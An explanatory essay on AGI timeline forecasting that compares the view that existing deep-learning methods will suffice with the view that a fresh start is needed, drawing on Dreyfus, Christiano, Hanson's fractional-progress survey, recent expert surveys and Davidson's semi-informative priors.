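# Whether human-level AI requires a fresh start or builds on existing methods, and what the answer does to forecasts

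## What a fresh start would replace, and why forecasts depend on it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and since about 2010 most of their progress has come from a family of methods called deep learning. They disagree about whether deep learning can be developed to human level or whether some basic part of it, perhaps all of it, must be replaced. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, calls this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI.

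Forecast dates also depend on how human-level AI is defined, and definitions that sound similar can give very different dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires that somebody deploy the machines, was 2116, 69 years later.

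### Existing methods

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers feed the network examples, and a training algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In a network trained on images, the first layers come to respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into shapes and faces. Deep learning means training a network with many layers in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) contrasts deep learning with older AI, in which programmers wrote the instructions by hand.

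Most leading AI systems use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Its distinctive mechanism, attention, gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. A large language model (LLM) is a network, now nearly always a transformer, that developers train first to predict text and then to perform particular tasks. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained for any particular task.

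Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own attempts instead of copying examples, and the algorithm makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right.

The newest addition to existing methods is extra computation when a model answers a question. Developers train the model to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chose the coffee bean. For most of the past decade, the gains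 came from bigger training runs. By the start of 2026, they came increasingly from the later stages of training and from this extra computation, so "existing methods" already covers more than it did three years ago.

### How far back to go

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, draws the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks appear in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and extra computation at answer time in 2024. If AGI needs a new paradigm (a family of methods with a shared basic design), how much existing work it would discard depends on where it branches off the tree. A branch at 2017 would discard much less than a branch at 1967.

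The mildest answer is that nothing basic needs replacing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects LLMs to reach human level by growing, with systems that are good at coding and research helping to produce the next generation. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but replace LLMs with networks that learn a model of the world. He told AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025).

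Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to restart from an earlier point and combine deep learning with something else, such as reasoning by explicit symbols and rules. Accounts differ on how much earlier. Alexander reads him as keeping the insights of deep learning, while Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of their range, among those who doubt how capable deep learning can ever become.

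The most drastic of the four positions is that a fresh start would replace deep learning itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to this view, since he expects human-level AI to come from a new learning algorithm modelled on the brain. Even this fresh start might keep neural networks. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use them in some form, because the human brain is a neural network.

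Not all the proposals fit on this line. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects more to pretraining than to neural networks, because he wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human text.

Sarma and colleagues put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s if extending LLMs is enough, in the mid-2030s to the 2040s if it takes targeted changes of architecture, and in the 2050s or later if deep learning has to be replaced. The order makes sense, but the last date also assumes that a replacement would be slow to find. Someone could agree that deep learning has to be replaced and still expect a replacement sooner.

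Surveys tend not to distinguish between degrees of fresh start. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and the panel behind it thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning (lasting learning while a system is in use) and a structured memory of past episodes. Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun, but the support is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who expects AGI from LLMs plus two or three new training techniques can answer "unlikely" to a question about scaling, and so can one who would scrap neural networks altogether. The answers also predate most of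 the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Where to start counting

What must be rebuilt and where to start counting progress are separate questions, but people often assume that answering the first also answers the second.

Suppose a forecaster treats each year without AGI as a failed attempt and lowers the odds for the following year. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, gives about 70 failures. Counting from the rise of deep learning around 2010 gives about 16, so the odds for next year are higher, even though the world is the same in both cases. Neither starting point commits the forecaster to a view about LLMs. Someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end may still count from 1956, because chips, data and trained researchers accumulate whichever algorithm is popular, while someone who thinks LLMs are enough may count from 2010, because the earlier failures were failures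 of other methods.

Replacing a method would set progress back to zero only if the replacement reused nothing from earlier work. A new learning algorithm that ran on today's chips would reuse a great deal.

### The tree and the moon

The classic warning against measuring progress on an approach that may not reach its goal comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a field that mostly wrote programs to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he repeatedly found a quick, striking success followed by a stall. In machine translation, his clearest example, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but five government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years without getting good translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had reviewed that work, had already explained that the early results misled people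 because researchers had solved many problems, but only the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

Leading researchers of the time pictured intelligence as a continuum, with their programs at the low end and humans further along, and saw no reason why the programs should not keep moving along it. Dreyfus compared them to a man inching up the last branches of a tree towards the moon, who would do better to climb down and work on discovering fire and the wheel. He later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of it as the claim that researchers have from the outset been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its far end, so that even a trivial advance counts as progress. She credits the version with a monkey in the tree to his brother Stuart, an engineer, and finds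 the same thinking in the reception of GPT-3, an LLM from 2020 that admirers called a step toward general intelligence.

Dreyfus opened his paper with a forecast he thought absurd. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus mocked the progress to date. One celebrated "new" machine proof, about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, had already been published by Pappus around the year 300. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 59 years after Simon's deadline, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years.

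This outcome supports only part of Dreyfus's argument. The rule-based programs he attacked did stall, and the field eventually changed its approach. But he blamed the digital computer itself. He held that everyday language and unstructured problems would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", yet neural networks running on digital chips now converse fluently in many languages. The field needed a new way of programming computers, and one already existed when he wrote. Newspapers had covered Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a rudimentary neural network, in 1958, but its descendants succeeded only after decades of better chips, more data and improved training.

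The first-step fallacy is to treat early success as proof that a path reaches the goal. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that the path stops short. Mitchell's complaint about GPT-3 was fair in that nobody in 2020 could have predicted from the model what LLMs would do six years later. But GPT-3 turned out to be an early step towards a lot of later progress.

### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2016 that people might instead build human-level AI from roughly the techniques they already knew, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI". His main reason was that, over some thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required someone to understand thinking first.

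Christiano put the chance of this above 10%, without claiming that it would happen. That was enough for his purpose, because he wanted alignment researchers to start on the case they could already study instead of waiting for an unknown design. A 10% chance is compatible with Dreyfus's argument about the first-step fallacy. The two positions conflict only if one exaggerates both, taking Dreyfus to claim that the present path must fail and Christiano to claim that it must succeed.

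Christiano's definition also shows that the debate depends on what counts as a new method. He wrote a year before the transformer, which could be seen as a new idea about intelligence or as better engineering within deep learning. LLMs are already a replacement on a strict reading of "the methods of 2016", but they are probably prosaic by Christiano's test. A forecaster who says that existing methods will or will not suffice therefore has to specify the date they are judged from and how much they can change and still count as the same methods. For a forecast made now, a workable definition of existing methods is deep learning as practised in 2026: large neural networks, pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. LeCun's proposal then counts as a replacement, although it keeps deep learning.

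### Putting the chances together

Once the line is fixed, the disagreement fits into a short formula. Let *s* be the chance that existing methods suffice, *a* the chance that they reach human level by a given date if they do suffice, and *r* the chance that a replacement gets there by that date if they do not. Then

chance of arrival by the date = (*s* × *a*) + ((1 − *s*) × *r*)

This example covers ten years and sets *a* at 70% purely for illustration. If *s* is 60% and *r* is 25%, the first part is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the total is 52%. Varying *s* and *r* gives four results.

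| Chance of a replacement within ten years (*r*) | Existing methods 60% likely to suffice | Existing methods 20% likely to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52% | 34% |
| 5% | 44% | 18% |

Lowering confidence in existing methods from 60% to 20% lowers the forecast by 18 percentage points in the upper row and 26 in the lower. The drop is always the change in *s* multiplied by the gap between *a* and *r*. If a replacement would arrive as soon as existing methods would succeed, the gap is zero, and two people could disagree completely about LLMs but give the same date.

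Reading down the columns is more instructive, I think, for anyone inclined to doubt LLMs.

Cutting *r* from 25% to 5% lowers the total by 8 points for someone who puts *s* at 60%, and by 16 points for someone who puts it at 20%. With *r* at 25%, the replacement contributes 20 points of the doubter's 34%. A doubter's forecast therefore depends mainly on how quickly a replacement could arrive, which the AAAI survey, for instance, doesn't cover.

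The formula ignores the possibility that a replacement arrives first even though existing methods would eventually have sufficed. Counting that case would raise the total slightly. A consistent forecaster's total should not depend on how broadly "existing methods" is defined. If the term covers everything in deep learning, *s* rises, but *a* must fall because the first branch now includes slower routes.

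The two branches may also interact, because LLMs that could never reach human level themselves might still help people find what does. In that case, *r* would rise as LLMs improve. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism on which LLMs could not help in this way, because finding a new architecture takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against that view, but it is not decisive, because VentureBeat describes human researchers as still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

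## Asking researchers how far the field has come

One obvious source for the numbers in a formula like this is the opinion of AI researchers. Most surveys ask them when human-level AI will arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked them about past progress instead.

After a 2012 conference on probability in AI, Hanson guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, and that the pace had not noticeably picked up. He reported in *AI Progress Estimate* that a few others there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked about 15 specialists he met at workshops, talks and private events how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. He wanted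 them to judge the subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years before, because people looking back can define a subfield to include only what went well.

*Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists the answers by subfield. The last column of this selection adds the year each subfield would reach human level if it continued at the pace its specialist reported.

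| Subfield | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not recorded | 2093 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | after 3990 |
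| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 2196 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 2396 |

A subfield that covers 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years needs 400 years in total, so 380 remain. At 10%, it needs 200 years and 180 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from all the answers to a median of 372 years from 2020, which is exactly what a 5% answer from 2012 gives. That calculation treats AI as human-level once the median subfield reaches human level, and it assumes that the average pace of the past twenty years continues.

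The second assumption has weaker support than the survey's reputation suggests. In its first summary, AI Impacts reported that only one respondent saw progress accelerating, but the table below it lists four. In the group's later count, four respondents saw progress speeding up, three saw it holding steady, two saw it slowing and six gave no answer. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later. Three of those respondents placed the change within the previous five years, roughly when deep learning took off.

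### Linear and logarithmic distance

Whether 5% progress in twenty years means centuries to go also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and must double forty times to reach the goal. After twenty years it has covered about 0.0001% of the distance on a linear scale, where every unit counts the same, and half of it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. Here is how someone would answer Hanson's question at different points along the way.

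| Year of the question | Covered in last 20 years, linear | Years left by Hanson's arithmetic | Covered in last 20 years, logarithmic | Years really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | about 21 million | 50% | 20 |
| 30 | 0.1% | about 20,000 | 67% | 10 |
| 36 | 6% | 300 | 83% | 4 |
| 39 | 50% | 20 | 95% | 1 |

Hanson's arithmetic works perfectly on the logarithmic figures but fails badly on the linear ones. The row for year 36 is the most troubling, because 6% is a typical answer to his question, yet the end is only four years away.

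The same example can also be used to defend Hanson, though. Half of that 6% arrived in the final year, so anyone measuring on a linear scale would have noticed enormous acceleration, but the people he asked in 2012 noticed none. Whatever they meant by 5%, progress seemed steady to them.

Over the twenty years before the survey, the computing available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If each thousandfold increase covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI, the other 95% takes nineteen more, or 10^57 times as much computing. Critics of the survey did a more careful calculation, treating growth in the economy and in computing per dollar separately, and got 10^53. Either figure implies far more computation than the evolution of animal and human brains could have involved. Since evolution did produce human intelligence, the critics reject the extrapolation and expect researchers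 to perceive faster progress towards the end. They point to chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed, but which most people would rate as much less than 90% of the way to human ability.

This objection to the 372-year estimate seems strong, but it assumes that computing power is what limits progress. Someone who thinks AI lacks a basic idea can accept the calculation and still say that no amount of computing power would have helped. That person also has no reason to trust Hanson's extrapolation, because researchers don't discover a missing idea at a steady rate of 5% every twenty years.

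### The oldest answers, fourteen years later

The early answers are now old enough to check. At the pace Mitchell reported in 2012, analogical reasoning should have advanced by another 3.5% of the distance to human level by 2026. Her own research used letter-string puzzles, such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" In an informal test in the early 2020s, one of OpenAI's language models solved nine out of ten such puzzles, missing one that required going backwards from the end of the alphabet. Letter puzzles are a narrow test of analogy, and a system can pass them without being able to see that a method from one science would work in another, but 3.5% still looks far too low.

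Robotic grasping has progressed less. Dollar's 2014 answer implies less than another 0.6% of progress by 2026, which again looks too low, but robots remain well short of people. The AAAI panel wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though it saw no intrinsic obstacle and thought that some or most of the building blocks might exist. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports AI researcher Ege Erdil's prediction that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Since he predicts this for 2027, robots presumably can't do it as of December 2026.

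The projections are most clearly wrong about language. Cardie's answer of 20% implies human-level language processing in 2093. Kautz, asked about language three years later, said 10%, which implies 2196, despite seeing progress accelerate. They were judging much the same subject, yet the twofold difference between their answers moved the date by a century. LLMs were holding fluent conversations within seven years of Kautz's answer.

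### Hanson's reply

AI Impacts had put a similar question to a larger group in its 2016 survey, asking machine learning researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it. Two-thirds of them said progress was accelerating. Extrapolating from 107 of their answers gives a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056, a tenth of the wait implied by Hanson's sample. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, their median answer also corresponded to 2056. Other ways of asking produced less consistent dates.

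Hanson replied by email in February 2020 that he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts do the same. The gap narrowed when AI Impacts applied that limit.

| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

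So Hanson was right that experience matters, although eight people is a very small sample and 142 years is still far below 372. But the reason it matters gives his argument little support. Someone who joined the field in 2011 was averaging five years of rapid progress, while a veteran was averaging those years with fifteen or more slow ones. They could agree completely about the current pace and still produce forecasts a century apart. AI Impacts also considers whether newcomers overrate the progress they have seen, but progress since 2016 has fit the newcomers' forecasts better than the veterans'.

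The remaining gap may come from differences in the subfields covered. Hanson had asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which the 2016 survey left out. A survey restricted to machine learning could miss the subfields that delay human-level AI.

### Existing methods and dates

Two of Hanson's respondents were also involved in the 2025 AAAI report, in which 76% of those who answered doubted that scaling would yield AGI. Rossi commissioned the report as the association's president, and Kautz sat on the panel. Of the 475 people who took part in the survey, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe a group smaller than 475.

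In its reasoning questions, AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. This result bears more directly on whether a fresh start is needed, because it concerns what respondents would add.

The largest source of dates is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with 2,778 researchers. Its lead author, Katja Grace, and her co-authors published the results in a journal in 2025. The medians of 2047 for human-level machines and 2116 for full automation come from this survey. Sarma and colleagues note that the same questions had given 2060 and 2164 a year earlier, and that a change of wording can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

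Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the 2047 date was calculated from these answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement.

The most recent date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical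 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked members how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but with the year 2047.

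The experts' median date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including it gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so even odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s. That is about a decade later than researchers said in 2023, even though LEAP's target is easier because it leaves out physical work. The limit on cost, the need for the panel to agree, and the choice of experts may each explain some of the difference. Only 63 of the 277 experts in an earlier wave were computer scientists, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

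On questions that have already been resolved, experts have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In the same wave, the institute asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. METR, which measures this, published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

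In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same pattern across the past 18 months. His starkest case is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026. Todd's own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He attributes part of his error to reading scores linearly. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like one from 10% to 12%.

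That is a reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late, but we can't use it to work out better dates. The forecasts that missed were about benchmarks and mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, but most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Whether doubters give later dates

None of these surveys shows that the 76% who doubt scaling also forecast later dates for AGI. The AAAI figure measures opinion on whether existing methods will suffice, the 2023 medians are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and the two surveys used different samples. LEAP is better suited to testing the link, because in spring 2026 the institute asked the same panelists for a date and for the factors that would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its published highlights give the dates but don't relate them to the factors.

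The closest evidence is from August and September 2025, when LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Panelists who gave low odds often explained that LLMs could not do such work and that it would take new architectures. In mathematics, doubt about existing methods did go with lower expectations, and the doubters turned out to be wrong within about a year. But their low odds don't show when they expected AGI, because a panelist who thought a new architecture was necessary might have expected one in five years or in fifty.

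## Davidson's forecast from the date at which research began

Survey answers depend on how close researchers believe AI is to human level. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI without using any such belief. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned each year only how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then estimates what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

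Davidson adds to the usual definition of AGI the condition that the system must cost no more than a human doing the same work. His forecast from the end of 2020 had a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The method starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's question of how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance are equally likely. These assumptions give a probability of (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). You get the same result if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the share of days with a sunrise.

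Davidson applies the rule to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial and the arrival of AGI as a success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding two imaginary years, one of them a success, makes the record one success in 66 years. The chance of another failure is therefore 65/66 in 2021, 66/67 in 2022, and so on up to 80/81 in 2036. The product of these fractions is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

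Davidson thinks this is much too high, because in 1956, with only the two imaginary years as evidence, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also changes with the length chosen for a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones, although the facts about AI are the same.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a forum post of the report's summary. He pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were themselves wildly optimistic, since they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. He added that the length of a trial stops mattering after a few decades.

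Davidson agreed about the length of trials but not about the optimism. Even in a list of the best examples of quick, dramatic technical progress, the average he found was more than 50 years. He also showed that Laplace's rule does badly once a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. Under the rule, AGI was almost certain by 2020, so the fact that it hadn't arrived raises "impossible" above 90% and cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to under 2%. If the first-year chance in 1956 is set at 1/100 instead of 1/2, "impossible" rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%.

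### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the forecaster should choose it so that earlier failures reveal very little about the chances afterwards. The trial definition sets what counts as one attempt, such as a year or a given rise in research effort. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds to the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule, applied to AGI, uses a first-trial probability of 1/2, a start-time of 1956, one-year trials and one virtual success.

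If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*X* + *n*/*v*)

Someone who starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and sees 100 years of failure lowers the estimate to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the first drop far too large and the last too small. If the annual chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have had only about a 37% chance, so seeing one should shift the estimate by more than a tenth. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped him connect the number of virtual successes to historical comparisons. The connection is that if AGI resembles several kinds of project that differ in difficulty, nobody should hold the initial estimate very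 firmly.

With one virtual success, the algebra is short. The initial estimate is then worth *X* imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. After *n* real failures the record has one success in *X* + *n* trials, so the next trial fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1) / (*X* + *n*), and the one after that with probability (*X* + *n*) / (*X* + *n* + 1). When *m* of these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, leaving (*X* + *n* − 1) / (*X* + *n* − 1 + *m*). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is therefore

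*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

For 2021 to 2036, *m* is 16, and the formula reproduces Davidson's results.

| *X* | Start date | Failures by end of 2020 (*n*) | Calculation | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 64 | 16/81 | 20% |
| 300 | 1956 | 64 | 16/379 | 4% |
| 100 | 1956 | 64 | 16/179 | 9% |
| 100 | 2000 | 20 | 16/135 | 12% |

The formula reaches 50% when *m* equals *X* − 1 + *n*. With *X* at 300 and a start in 1956, the 50% point was 363 years away at the end of 2020, close to the 372 years that AI Impacts calculated from the answers of Hanson's specialists. The match is a coincidence, because Hanson asked about progress and Davidson leaves out evidence of progress.

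### Where 1/300 comes from

There is no record of how often attempts to build AGI succeed, so Davidson looks for comparable efforts and estimates a first-trial probability from each.

| Comparison | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | most |
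| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | some |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

He bases the top row on 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that failed, and he tries to correct for that in his conservative estimate by giving AGI a 25% chance in the first century of research. The second row rests on only two events, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third row checks the method itself. If ten ambitious technologies each got a high annual chance of success, the method would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred. The last row uses data AI Impacts collected on how long conjectures stay open. It is the best data of the four, but proving a theorem is probably not much like building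 AGI.

From these Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular explainer, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the forecast for 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheaply turning lead into gold. Davidson answers the worry that his method would also predict the philosopher's stone by arguing that the inputs would differ. No serious field is trying to make the stone, people began looking for it much earlier, and there is far more reason to think it impossible, whereas human beings prove that general intelligence can exist.

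Sempere's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the forecast may count the same failures twice. People in 2021 called AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work had not produced it. If that knowledge lowered the first-trial probability, the formula lowers the forecast a second time for the same 65 years. Davidson replied that the description would also have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range. If it did, his forecasts are too low.

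### Why the start date matters so little

The formula adds *X* − 1 and *n*, so changing the start date matters only if the failures it adds or removes are a large part of the total. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures. With *X* at 1000, the forecast stays at 1.5%, and with *X* at 300, it rises from 4.2% to 4.8%. The date makes much difference only when the first-trial probability is high. At 1/50, the same move raises the forecast from 12% to 19%.

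A much earlier start date lowers the forecast a lot if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. On that assumption, if people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, 1/300 gives 0.2% by 2036. Davidson also tried weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then came to between 139 and 220 modern years, which gives a forecast of about 3%.

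Past failure alone justifies only limited pessimism. If we start with Laplace's extreme optimism about the first year and add 220 failures from before 1956, the formula still gives 16/301, or about 5%. In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't justify a figure below 5% for 2036. A forecaster who says 1% needs some other reason, such as having expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries, or evidence about how limited current systems are.

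### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because, in a standard economic model of research, each 1% increase in cumulative effort raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage.

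A field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number of these trials every year. American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, a rate Davidson takes as typical, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year. AI therefore completed about 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical field. If *X* stays at 300 for a typical field, *n* becomes 160 and *m* becomes 40, and the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, twice the calendar figure.

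Faster growth also makes the start date more important. With 16% growth, there are about 3.5 trials a year. If *X* is 100, a start in 1956 gives 224 failures and a forecast of 15%, while a start in 2000 gives 70 failures and a forecast of 25%.

The third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson took GPT-3 as the largest training run so far, at about 3 × 10^23 operations and $4.6 million. He expected that by 2036 computing would be 100 times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

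Two of Davidson's compute calculations show that a later start can raise the forecast even when each trial has a lower chance of success. The first starts counting in 1956 and gives AGI even odds by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, a rough estimate of what a human brain performs in 30 years. The second starts at 10^21 operations, about two weeks of a brain's activity, and reaches even odds at 10^41, an estimate of the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution that he took from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. If spending reaches $100 million, the second gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9% for the first. The second is higher because it counts only about 2.5 factors of ten of computation as failure up to GPT-3, while the first counts nearly 18, starting from what a dollar bought in 1956.

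Here are the results for all three definitions. The high estimates combine a high first-trial probability with fast growth in researchers or computing.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

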